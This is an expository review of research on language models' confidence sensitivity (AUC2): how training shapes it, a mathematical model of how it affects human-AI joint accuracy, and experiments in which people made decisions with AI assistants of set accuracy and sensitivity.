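Dai and Wang also compared rating scales from 0–5 to 0–100, and 0–20 did best for every model. They calculated meta-*d*′ from the shares of right and wrong answers rated above a high cut-off. Switching from the usual scale to 0–20 raised meta-*d*′ from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.22 to 1.34 for Qwen3-30B.

These gains are small. If the scores follow bell curves, meta-*d*′ calculated this way equals the separation (*d*) and can be converted to AUC2, which improves by at most about 0.02 for any model. Dai and Wang also report higher M-ratios, but they calculate *d*′ from confidence too, which makes the ratios hard to interpret. Cacioli dropped the M-ratio for open-ended questions because of the same problem.

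A badly chosen scale does more harm. When the lowest allowed rating was 60, the models kept to numbers near the top instead of spreading their ratings over the new range. GPT-5.2's meta-*d*′ fell to 1.38, equivalent to a loss of about 0.07 in AUC2. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell well outside the range. A developer can easily switch to a 0–20 scale, but this will not fix a model's poor sensitivity.

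### Training a model to state its confidence

Larger gains come from training. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state their confidence in their answers. They sampled several answers to each training question, measured how often the answers agreed, and calculated how accurate the model was at each level of agreement. They used that accuracy as the target confidence, so if answers with 80% agreement were right 60% of the time, the target was 60%. They then trained the model to give its most common answer together with the target, adding a little random noise to the number so that the model would not just learn a few round values.

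In effect, the training teaches the model to include information from repeated samples in the confidence it states. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but it is necessary only during training. Afterwards, the model gives its confidence along with a single answer.

The table shows AUC2 for GPT-4.1-mini after training on three sets of questions together. The last column is for a version also trained to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

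| Test questions | Before | After | After training on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert multiple choice | 0.52 | 0.67 | |
| School mathematics | 0.53 | 0.77 | |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains did not come from better answers. This makes the study unusually good evidence that developers can raise sensitivity without raising accuracy. The gains were smaller on subjects outside the training, averaging 0.05. Training a model on one confidence task, either stating a number or comparing two questions, did not improve it at the other. Training on both helped GPT-4.1-mini with both, but it made Llama slightly worse at comparing.

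In a further test, Steyvers and colleagues skipped the correction for actual accuracy and trained the model to report raw agreement. Its sensitivity, measured by AUC2, stayed about the same, but its calibration was much worse.

Another option is to train a separate output to predict whether an answer is right, instead of using the model's stated confidence. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports an AUC2 of 0.88 for such a component, compared with 0.80 for three standard statistical models doing the same job. With a cut-off of 0.5, 95% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 76% of all the right answers.

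### How post-training affects confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then train it further to give good answers, a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and the training rewards the good ones.

Reinforcement learning tends to raise a model's confidence overall. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) shows this in a small model, whose probabilities became concentrated on fewer tokens during training. This overall increase can harm calibration without affecting sensitivity.

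The evidence on sensitivity is mixed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an average AUC2 of 0.88 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.81 after reinforcement learning, and 0.79 after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The starting models had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning seems able to repair a model's confidence after reinforcement learning.

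Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that sensitivity varied with the training method. They trained copies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in different ways on the same mathematics problems, then tested whether token probabilities before any reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve. AUC2 was 0.59 for the original model, 0.53 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. A value below 0.5 means that confidence tended to be higher on the problems the model went on to fail. The best result, 0.64, came from on-policy distillation, in which a larger model corrects the smaller one's own attempts token by token.

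The order changed after reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote, either among all of them or only among the most confident 10%. Restricting the vote to the confident solutions raised the share of problems answered correctly from 57.4% to 62.8% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the copy with supervised fine-tuning. Two of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the reversal is large.

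The two studies disagree about supervised fine-tuning, possibly because they used different kinds of training examples. The model in *Know When You're Wrong* learned reasoning tasks from its own correct solutions, while the model in the study by Li and colleagues learned from another model's solutions. Imitating another model's solutions may teach a model to write confidently about things it cannot work out itself. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that the effect of post-training on metacognition is not yet well established.

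The reward used in training may matter more than the type of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, so it gives the model no reason to rate a doubtful answer lower. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) tests a reward for ranking answers well by confidence, using Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several facts. The score was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.51 for RLCR, which rewards calibrated confidence. Lower is better, but the score also improves with accuracy, so better sensitivity may not explain the whole difference. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning, warns that methods that improve only calibration or only AUC2 can worsen the other.

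## A model of how sensitivity changes joint accuracy

Developers can try to make an AI right more often or make its confidence more informative, and the better choice depends on how much each would help the person who uses the AI. Li and Steyvers built a mathematical model that predicts joint accuracy from the AI's accuracy, its separation (*d*), and the person's own accuracy. In the model, the person makes the best choice that the confidence score allows on every question, so real people may do worse than it predicts.

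### From a confidence score to a chance of being right

Write θ for the AI's accuracy. The model uses the two bell curves that define separation, one for the log-odds of the AI's scores when it is right and one for when it is wrong, each with standard deviation σ. A person who sees a score wants to know the chance that this particular answer is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives that chance in log-odds:

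log-odds of being right = logit(θ) + *d*(*x* − *m*)/σ.

Here *x* is the log-odds of the score, *m* is the midpoint between the two means, and logit(θ) is the log-odds of θ. A score at the midpoint is equally typical of right and wrong answers, so the chance that the answer is right stays at θ. Each standard deviation above or below the midpoint raises or lowers the log-odds that the answer is right by *d*, so the same increase in *x* is stronger evidence when the AI is more sensitive.

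Suppose an AI is right 66% of the time and has a separation of 1, which corresponds to an AUC2 of 0.76. The log-odds of its scores average 3 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 2. A typical correct answer then scores 95% and a typical wrong one 73%. This AI is overconfident, because by the formula an answer with a score of 90% has only a 68% chance of being right, and one with a score of 99% has an 88% chance.

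### The switch point

Write *c* for the person's accuracy, and suppose for now that they are equally likely to be right on every question. They should take the AI's answer when its chance of being right is higher than *c*, and otherwise keep their own. The score at which the two chances are equal is the switch point. Setting the log-odds above equal to logit(*c*) and solving for *x* gives

*x** = *m* + σ(logit(*c*) − logit(θ))/*d*.

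For a person who is right 55% of the time, the overconfident AI's switch point is a score of about 75%. Perfect recalibration would lower the switch point to 55%, but the same answers would still be above it because rescaling keeps the scores in the same order. In the model, calibration therefore doesn't affect joint accuracy, as long as the person knows what the scores mean.

### The formula for joint accuracy

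Two shares are still missing: how many of the AI's correct answers fall below the switch point, and how many of its wrong ones. They are Φ(*r*) and Φ(*r* + *d*), where

*r* = (logit(*c*) − logit(θ))/*d* − *d*/2.

The person keeps their own answer on all these questions and is right on a share *c* of them. They accept the AI's remaining answers, including a share 1 − Φ(*r*) of its correct ones. Adding the two sources of correct answers gives

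joint accuracy = *c*[θΦ(*r*) + (1 − θ)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + θ[1 − Φ(*r*)].

Suppose the person with *c* = 0.55 and the AI from the example answer 1,000 questions. The AI gets 660 right and 340 wrong. About 111 of the right answers and 175 of the wrong ones fall below the switch point. The person answers these 286 questions alone and gets 157 right. They accept the AI's other answers, 549 of which are right, for a total of 706 right answers, compared with 660 if they had accepted every AI answer.

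The table shows the results for the same person with five different AIs, which are the ones Li and Steyvers later gave to volunteers.

| AI accuracy | AUC2 | Correct AI answers rejected | Wrong AI answers rejected | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 17% | 51% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 13% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 4% | 93% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 5% | 95% | 77% |

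The last AI is 11 points less accurate than the others, but it leads to higher joint accuracy than three of them. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion scenario. Its margin over the AI with an AUC2 of 0.89 is only about 1.5 points, and the AI with both the higher accuracy and the higher sensitivity still leads to the highest joint accuracy.

The first improvements in sensitivity add little to joint accuracy. An AUC2 of 0.76 is about halfway from no sensitivity to perfect sensitivity, but it produces only a quarter of the possible gain. At 0.64, the gain is about one point. This AI is more accurate than the person, so the person should reject an answer only if the score lowers its chance of being right from 66% to below 55%, and a score with low sensitivity seldom lowers it that far.

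The model can also compare real systems. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more accurate than Llama-4-Maverick (78% against 76%) but had a lower AUC2 (0.79 against 0.84). The model predicts a joint accuracy of about 80% with either system for a person who is right 55% of the time, but 84.3% with Gemini and 85.1% with Llama for a person who is right 75% of the time. Gemini's AUC2 is doubtful, so this comparison only illustrates that the better adviser can depend on the person's own accuracy. A more accurate person is more likely to be right on the questions where the AI's confidence is low, so they benefit more from knowing which questions those are.

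### The most that sensitivity can add

Without sensitivity, the person can only follow whichever of the two is more accurate overall, so the best joint accuracy is the larger of θ and *c*. Some real systems come close to this case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) plots an AI's confidence separately for its right and wrong answers on each dataset. On some datasets, the two distributions overlap so heavily that confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

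With perfect sensitivity, the person accepts every correct answer from the AI and rejects every wrong one. Joint accuracy is then

θ + (1 − θ)*c*.

Sensitivity can add at most the difference between these two limits, which is (1 − θ)*c* if the AI is more accurate and θ(1 − *c*) if the person is. In both cases, this is the accuracy of the less accurate one multiplied by the error rate of the more accurate one. For an AI at 66% and a person at 55%, it is 0.34 × 0.55, or about 19 percentage points. The maximum is 25 points, when both are right half the time.

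In the same limits, perfect sensitivity can make up for much lower accuracy. A perfectly sensitive AI matches an insensitive one of accuracy θ if its own accuracy is (θ − *c*)/(1 − *c*). If the person's accuracy *c* is 55%, a perfectly sensitive AI with 24% accuracy would be as useful as an insensitive one with 66% accuracy. A real AI is unlikely to be both this inaccurate and this sensitive, but in the model, the AI's accuracy matters little when the person can identify its every error.

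The gain from sensitivity shrinks as the AI's accuracy approaches 100%. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 55%, perfect sensitivity adds at most 0.05 × 0.55, or 2.75 percentage points. Joint accuracy is still 95.0% with an AUC2 of 0.76, and rises to 95.3% with 0.89 and 96.9% with 0.99. These gains are small because the answer of such an accurate AI is usually more likely to be right than the person's, even when its score is low. With an AUC2 of 0.89, only 24% of the AI's wrong answers fall below the switch point, compared with 73% for the AI that is right 66% of the time.

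A gain of two or three points could still matter in a field like medicine, where each error may be serious. With perfect sensitivity, the only errors left are those the person also makes, which are a share 1 − *c* of the AI's errors. A person with 55% accuracy would therefore remove 55% of the AI's errors, whether the AI started with 34 in 100 or 5 in 100.

The gain also disappears as the person's accuracy approaches zero, because someone who is always wrong cannot replace a bad answer with a good one. Li and Steyvers describe this person as performing at chance and conclude that they should always defer to the AI, whatever its sensitivity. However, they set *c* at 0.01, which is much lower than the accuracy of guessing on most multiple-choice questions (25% with four options). Paired with an AI that has 66% accuracy and an AUC2 of 0.99, someone who is right 25% of the time reaches about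 73%, seven points more than by always deferring. Inversion scenarios are possible here too. The same person reaches 68% with an AI that has 60% accuracy and an AUC2 of 0.99, but only 66% with an insensitive AI that has 66% accuracy.

### When the person's own confidence varies

Most people are surer of some answers than others. Li and Steyvers extend the model to include this by letting the log-odds of the person's confidence also follow a bell curve. The person then has a different switch point for each question. The surer they are, the more confident the AI must be for them to accept its answer, and when they are guessing, they accept almost any answer it gives. Joint accuracy is the average of the earlier formula over all levels of the person's confidence. This average has no exact formula, but Li and Steyvers give an approximation that is within 1% of the numerical result. They find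 inversion scenarios in this version too.

In the extension, the AI's sensitivity adds less because the person can already use their own confidence to decide whose answer to use. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the other half, and knows which half is which. Their overall accuracy is still 55%. If an insensitive AI is right 66% of the time, they can keep their own answers on the first half and accept the AI's on the second. This gives a joint accuracy of 78%, compared with at most 66% for the person with constant confidence. The limit with perfect sensitivity is still about 85%, since it depends only on the person's average accuracy.

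For this person, raising the AI's AUC2 from 0.50 to 0.99 adds about 5 points to joint accuracy instead of 16. The inversion also almost disappears, since joint accuracy is about 78% with the 55%-accurate AI that has an AUC2 of 0.99, and practically the same with the insensitive 66%-accurate AI. So the large gains in the table apply to someone who cannot tell their own good answers from their bad ones. People who can tell gain less from a sensitive AI, though a highly sensitive one still helps them.

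### What the person needs to know

The model assumes that the person knows their own accuracy. If they don't, they will put the switch point in the wrong place. Suppose a person is right 55% of the time but believes they are right 80% of the time. With the AI at 66% and an AUC2 of 0.76, they reject too many good answers, and joint accuracy is 65% instead of 71%. They would do slightly better by accepting every AI answer. With an AUC2 of 0.99, the same mistake lowers joint accuracy by only half a percentage point, because few answers have scores between the right switch point and the wrong one. High sensitivity therefore also makes joint accuracy depend less on the person's judgment about when to switch.

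*Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, a society for operations research, describes a study that similarly found AI assistance helped most when workers were less skilled but well calibrated about their own performance. The model predicts both conditions. With a perfectly sensitive AI, a person gains θ(1 − *c*) over working alone. This gain is larger when the person is less accurate, but they need to know that they are less accurate to get it.

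The person must also know what the AI's scores mean. In the earlier example, someone who took the overconfident scores literally would switch at 55% instead of 75%. This would lower joint accuracy only from 70.6% to 70.0%. The loss can be much larger when the scores are further off, as with the AI that gives 100% to its right answers and 99% to its wrong ones.

People could learn the right switch point from experience. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) studied how hard this is for yes-or-no decisions in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. They measure both the person's and the AI's confidence as the chance that the right answer is "yes". The two are aligned if "yes" never becomes less likely to be right when either confidence rises. They prove that, with perfect alignment, the best rule has one switch point in the AI's confidence for each level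 of the person's confidence. A person with three levels of confidence has three switch points to learn. Without alignment, they might have to learn the best decision separately for every combination of their own confidence and the AI's. With 100 possible AI scores, that would be 300 combinations.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, proves that even if the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, a rational person may still be unable to find the best way to combine it with their own. Li and Steyvers avoid this problem by assuming that the person's chance of being right does not depend on the AI's score.

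### Independent errors

That assumption is the one most likely to fail, because questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. The formula uses the same *c* for the questions the person answers instead of the AI as for all the others. If the person who is 55% accurate overall were right on only 40% of the questions the AI gets wrong, joint accuracy with perfect sensitivity would be about 80%, not 85%.

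In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) presented an earlier model that allowed for such dependence. They applied the model to people and image classifiers that labeled the same noisy pictures. The estimated correlation between the human's and the machine's underlying confidence was about 0.4, which is lower than the 0.7 between two humans but well above zero.

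The independence assumption may become less accurate as the AI improves. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, studied a different rule for combining human and AI predictions that also assumes independence. They proved that as the AI approaches the best predictions its information allows, this assumption breaks down and the combined probabilities become increasingly miscalibrated.

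Dependence can do more than reduce the gain. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, considered two or more agents who all give perfectly calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no questions. They proved that any fixed rule for combining these probabilities will sometimes do worse than the least accurate agent, unless the rule essentially always follows the same one. Following whoever is more confident is one of the rules that can fail. Twenty questions are enough to show how:

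| Questions | Person's confidence | AI's confidence | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 80% | both |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | only the AI |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | only the person |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | neither |

Both are perfectly calibrated. The person, for instance, is right on 12 of the 15 questions answered with 80% confidence and on 3 of the 5 answered with 60%. Each is right on 15 of the 20 questions, or 75%. But whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong, so following that one gives only 12 correct answers, or 60%. Joint accuracy here depends mainly on how likely each is to be right given what the other says. Shared errors matter less, because the two have only two in common.

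Peng and colleagues identify two ways to avoid this problem. One is for the two agents' errors to be independent, as Li and Steyvers assume. The other is to learn from data how the two agents behave together. For example, someone who knew the table above would follow the less confident agent in every disagreement and get 18 right. It is also always safe to accept an answer that a calibrated agent gives a 100% chance of being right, because no other evidence can change that probability. An AI that is both calibrated and perfectly sensitive gives only scores of 0% and 100%, so a person can rely on it even when errors are dependent.

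*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) extends Li and Steyvers's model to correlated errors and offers a formula for the best possible joint accuracy. However, the formula's value is too high in a simple case. If two agents are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors and no sensitivity, the formula gives a joint accuracy of 90%. No rule can do better than 80% in this case, because nothing indicates which agent to believe when they disagree.

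Data make it easier to judge how much dependence matters in practice. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a conference version of Li and Steyvers's work, compares the model's predictions with results for 4,000 pairings of a person and an image classifier. The people never saw the classifier's answers. A rule picked the answer of whichever side had been more accurate at its stated level of confidence.

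Predicted and actual joint accuracy had a correlation of 0.92. Even a crude model could have achieved a high correlation, because the people and classifiers varied widely in accuracy and better members tend to make better pairs. Li and Steyvers also estimated the effect of the AI's sensitivity with the accuracy of both the person and the AI held fixed. This effect was 0.15 in the model's predictions and 0.07 in the actual results, so more sensitive AIs did improve joint accuracy, but by about half as much as predicted. Possible reasons are that the person's and the AI's errors are dependent and that real confidence scores don't follow two bell curves.

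### Answers that neither side gave

Li and Steyvers's model gives an upper bound only for a person who must choose between their own first answer and the AI's, although they describe it as an upper bound on how well a person can do. A person who learns that the AI is wrong can rule out its answer and choose any other option. Suppose the person with 55% accuracy answers four-option questions with the 66% accurate AI, and the person's wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. On 15% of the questions the AI gets wrong, the person has chosen the same wrong option. If they then guess among the other three, they get a third of these right. This raises their accuracy on the AI's errors from 55% to 60%, and the limit on joint accuracy with perfect sensitivity from 84.7% to 86.4%.

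With only two options, ruling out a wrong answer leaves the correct one, so a perfectly sensitive AI would lead to 100% joint accuracy even for a person who knows nothing. But a highly sensitive AI could also correct its own answers. For example, an AI with an accuracy of 66% and an AUC2 of 0.99 could reverse every answer that is more likely wrong than right, and would then be right about 95% of the time. A well-designed AI would therefore not combine low accuracy with very high sensitivity on yes-or-no questions. With more options, an AI may detect that its answer is probably wrong without being able to identify the right one, so inversion scenarios are more plausible.

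Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, build this link into a rival model of two-option decisions. The person doesn't pick one of two answers but adds up the evidence from both sides. The strength of the AI's evidence determines both how accurate it is and how informative its confidence is, so neither can change without the other. Write *z* for the inverse of Φ applied to an accuracy. If the person and the AI have no evidence in common and the person weighs everything correctly, then

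*z*(joint)² = *z*(person)² + *z*(AI)².

For a person at 55% and an AI at 66%, this gives a joint accuracy of 66.7%, less than one point above the AI alone. The gains of 10 or 16 points in Li and Steyvers's model depend on an AI whose confidence is far more informative than you would expect from its accuracy. But in both models, an ideal team never does worse than its better member. The average losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found in experiments must therefore come from something missing from the ideal case, such as people giving the AI's advice the wrong weight.

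With more than two options, combining the evidence can even lead to an answer that neither the AI nor the person chose, as Ferrario and colleagues also point out. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a method for doing this with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the AI's probability for each option by the chance that the person would have answered as they did if that option were correct. Suppose the AI gives red 45%, blue 40% and yellow 15%, and the person says yellow. From past answers, we know that this person says yellow 60% of the time when the answer is yellow, 30% when it is blue and 5% when it is red. The products are 0.09 for yellow, 0.12 for blue and 0.02 for red. Blue is now the most likely answer, at about 52%, although the AI chose red and the person chose yellow. The calculation needs the AI's probability for every option, not just its confidence in its top answer.

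Real people can also use information that isn't in any score. Kong and colleagues analyzed data from workers who answered multiple-choice questions on their own and then again after seeing an AI's response. For each disagreement, they simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and how often the AI got that question right over repeated attempts. With GPT-4o, the rule would have raised joint accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers themselves. Kong and colleagues think the workers did better because they could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

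## The experiment that varied sensitivity and accuracy separately

In 2025, Li and Steyvers wrote that no study had isolated the effect of metacognitive sensitivity on human-AI decisions. In their own test with image classifiers, a rule made the final choices. They therefore ran an experiment in which people made the choices, using AI assistants whose accuracy and sensitivity the researchers had set in advance.

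### Five assistants and a screen of dots

The 110 participants, all in the United States and aged 20 to 65, took part online for about half an hour and received $6. Each answered 100 questions. For each question, red, blue, yellow and green dots scrolled down the screen for three seconds, with only a third of the display visible at a time. The participant then had to name the most common color, which had 150 dots, while each of the others had 100.

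After the animation, the participant named a color and rated their confidence from 0 ("purely guessing") to 100 ("totally certain"). The screen then showed the assistant's answer and its confidence on the same scale. The participant could keep or change their answer and confidence before seeing the correct color.

Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each person to one of five assistants, with 21 to 23 people per assistant. Four of the assistants were right 66% of the time and had an AUC2 of 0.50, 0.76, 0.89 or 0.99. Li and Steyvers chose 66% because it was high enough to be useful but not so high that people would accept every answer. To test for an inversion scenario, they included a fifth assistant that had an AUC2 of 0.99 but was right only 55% of the time. Unaided people had scored about 55% in pilot studies, so this assistant was no better at the task than its users.

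### People decided better with more sensitive assistants

Across all five groups, accuracy rose from 55% before advice to 73% after it. The last column of the table gives the joint accuracy the model predicts for a person with the group's starting accuracy.

| AI accuracy | AUC2 | Before advice | After advice | Gain (points) | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 10 | 66% |
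| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 14 | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 20 | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 25 | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 21 | 78% |

Among the four equally accurate assistants, final accuracy rose with each increase in sensitivity. The first increase, from 0.50 to 0.76, was about half the range but added only two points, while the last, from 0.89 to 0.99, added five. This fits the pattern the model predicts.

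The group whose assistant was 55% accurate gives the clearest evidence that people used the confidence scores. They would have scored 55% by accepting every answer and 57% by ignoring the assistant. They scored 78%, so they must have judged fairly well which answers to accept.

Li and Steyvers tested the effect of sensitivity with a regression that predicts whether a final answer is correct. The regression allows for whether the person's first answer was correct and for differences between people, since one person's 100 answers are not independent. The coefficient for AUC2 was 1.62 (standard error 0.24, *p* < 0.001), so raising AUC2 by 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct final answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 1.18. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The raw accuracies of 67% and 78% give a smaller factor, about 1.75,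 partly because they are not adjusted for the lower starting accuracy of the group with the most sensitive assistant.

Two more tests assessed complementarity by comparing each person's final accuracy with a benchmark, the higher of the person's own starting accuracy and the assistant's 66%. In the first test, the odds of beating the benchmark were about seven times as high at an AUC2 of 0.99 as at 0.50 (coefficient 3.95, *p* = 0.003), although Li and Steyvers do not report the percentages of people who beat it. In the second, the difference between final accuracy and the benchmark rose by about 10 percentage points over the same range (coefficient 0.20 per unit of AUC2, *p* < 0.001).

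These groups avoided the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found in the average experiment. Even with the insensitive assistant, people ended up one point more accurate than the AI alone. Seeing the correct answer after every question may have helped them. Berger and colleagues found that such feedback is rare in these experiments.

### The test of the inversion scenario

Li and Steyvers then compared the 55% assistant with three of the 66% assistants and found that people made better decisions with the 55% assistant. The odds of a correct final answer with the insensitive assistant were 0.49 times the odds with the 55% assistant. The ratio was 0.56 for the assistant with an AUC2 of 0.76 and 0.74 for the one with an AUC2 of 0.89. All three differences were significant at the 5% level after correcting for multiple comparisons with the same group.

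The comparison with the 0.89 assistant is the closest of the three. The two groups finished five points apart (78% and 73%), but they started four points apart, so their gains were almost the same (21 and 20 points). Comparing gains is not quite fair, because people who start lower have more to gain from the same assistant. According to the model, the 0.89 group would have finished only 1.3 points higher if it had started at 57% instead of 53%. The regression also adjusts for first answers. The difference in starting accuracy therefore explains part of the difference in final accuracy, but probably not all of it.

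Li and Steyvers report no test between the two most sensitive assistants, which both led to 78%. This is the only pair that differs in accuracy but not in sensitivity, so it is the only direct evidence on what accuracy adds. Based on the reported spread within each group, the difference between them has a margin of error of about five points. The model predicts an advantage of about four points for the more accurate assistant, given where the two groups started. The result is consistent with both that prediction and no difference. The experiment would have needed nearly 50 people with each assistant, about twice as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

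No group had an assistant with both low accuracy and low sensitivity. The experiment therefore cannot test the model's prediction that, for these participants, sensitivity helps more when the AI is less accurate.

### How close people came to the model

The three groups whose assistant was 66% accurate and had some sensitivity scored two to four points below the model's predictions. The group with the insensitive assistant scored one point above its prediction, and the group with the 55% accurate assistant matched its prediction. Scores rose 11 points from the lowest sensitivity to the highest, compared with a predicted 16.

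This doesn't mean that people used the advice almost perfectly, because the predictions come from the simple version of the model. Participants could have done better than predicted by using their own varying confidence, or by choosing a third color when the assistant's confidence was very low. Li and Steyvers asked for people's confidence but do not report how well it separated their right answers from their wrong ones, so the ideal result for these participants is unknown. They also do not report how often people switched, or at what level of AI confidence.

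### What else may have differed between the assistants

Li and Steyvers assigned people to assistants at random, so the differences in final accuracy must come from the assistants or from chance. Sensitivity is the obvious explanation, but two details of the assistants could affect how we interpret the results.

Li and Steyvers give each assistant's accuracy and AUC2, but not its average confidence or its calibration. Changing an assistant's sensitivity always changes something else about its scores. A perfectly calibrated assistant with 66% accuracy and no sensitivity must give every answer a score of 66%. Under the model's bell curves, a calibrated assistant with an AUC2 of 0.99 would typically score its right answers above 99% and its wrong ones at about 1%. So as sensitivity rose across the assistants, the spread of their scores grew, their calibration changed, or both. The scores were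 also not chances of being right, because zero on the scale meant "purely guessing" and a guess among four colors is right 25% of the time.

In the model, calibration makes no difference to a person who knows what the confidence scores mean, and participants had 100 rounds of feedback to learn that. But calibration can matter a great deal in practice. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people logic puzzles and an AI with either well-calibrated or miscalibrated confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 points with the calibrated scores and by only 2 with the miscalibrated ones. People tended to accept wrong recommendations that came with high confidence and to reject correct ones that came with low confidence. Confident errors and correct answers given with low confidence also reduce sensitivity, so lower sensitivity may explain part of the difference.

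Poor calibration could therefore have limited some groups' performance in the dot experiment. But it is unlikely to explain the main result, because even good calibration could not have helped people identify which of the insensitive assistant's answers to reject.

The second detail is how the assistants' errors were spread across the questions. Under the model's assumptions, a person is equally likely to be right whether the AI is right or wrong. Li and Steyvers do not say whether their assistants made more errors on harder animations. Every animation had the same number of dots of each kind, so difficulty probably varied little. *Learning to Trust* (2026), a later experiment on how people learn to read AI confidence, generated 10,000 confidence scores for each condition and drew from them at random. If Li and Steyvers created their assistants in a similar way, the errors were unrelated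 to difficulty.

The results also suggest that people's errors did not overlap much with the assistant's. To reach 78% overall, people with the 55% assistant must have been right on at least 51% of the questions it got wrong, even if they were right every time it was. That is not far below their starting accuracy of 57%, although some of those answers may have been second guesses after ruling out the assistant's color. If the errors were close to independent, the experiment tested sensitivity under favorable conditions.

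### How far the results reach

Each group's average final accuracy has a margin of error of about three to four points, so the smallest differences between groups are uncertain. The two-point difference between the groups whose assistants had an AUC2 of 0.50 and 0.76 could easily be chance, but the 11-point difference between the 0.50 and 0.99 groups is unlikely to be.

An AUC2 of 0.99 is also well above that of real systems, which reach about 0.9 at best, so the assistant with 0.89 is the most realistic of the highly sensitive ones. People who used it finished six points above those with the insensitive assistant and four points above those with the 0.76 assistant.

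The experiment tested for inversion only with the 0.99 assistant, but the model predicts that inversion can also happen at realistic levels. For a person who is right 55% of the time, an AI with 60% accuracy and an AUC2 of 0.89 should give a joint accuracy of about 73%, compared with 71% for an AI with 66% accuracy and an AUC2 of 0.76. Researchers would need about 250 people with each assistant to detect a difference of two percentage points reliably.

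The confidence score was also unusually important in this task, because participants could not look at the dots again and the assistant gave no reasons for its answers. A person who asks a language model for advice can look up the facts or read its reasoning, as the workers in the data from Kong and colleagues may have done. Few people learn the right answer immediately after every decision, as the participants did. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a scan showed cancer, or may never find out.

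### Advisers matched to each person

The closest thing to a replication is *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026). It reports two preregistered laboratory experiments in Milan, with 46 and 43 people in the final analysis. Participants watched moving dots for half a second and judged their overall direction. Answers within 10 degrees of the true direction counted as accurate. Participants then rated their confidence, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction.

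Zonca and colleagues built seven advisers from each person's own results, and the person worked with each adviser for 54 trials. Two of the advisers had the person's accuracy and average confidence and differed only in sensitivity. These two were therefore equally overconfident on average, which addresses part of the calibration problem in Li and Steyvers's experiment. The correlation between confidence and being right was about 0.7 for one and about zero for the other. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an AUC2 of about 0.92, which is closer to real systems than 0.99. The participants' own correlation was only about 0.23, or an AUC2 of roughly 0.63.

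In the first experiment, people's accuracy rose by 11 points with the sensitive adviser. Only one of the seven advisers produced a larger gain, 16 points, and it was 20 points more accurate than the participant. In the second experiment, the corresponding gains were 15 and 17 points. An adviser no better at the task than the person could therefore help almost as much as one that was much better. The more accurate adviser still led to the larger gain, so this isn't an inversion scenario, but the difference in accuracy was also much larger than the 11 points that Li and Steyvers tested.

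Zonca and colleagues also calculated the best final answer for each trial, given everything the person could have known at that point. With the sensitive adviser, whose advice was more informative, people fell short of this optimum by 8 points in the first experiment and 6 in the second. With the insensitive adviser, they roughly matched it in both. The optimum takes the person's own varying confidence into account, which may be one reason the shortfall is larger than the two to four points in the dot-color experiment. The tasks also differ, because people judging a direction can settle on an answer between their own and the adviser's, while people naming a color have to choose one.

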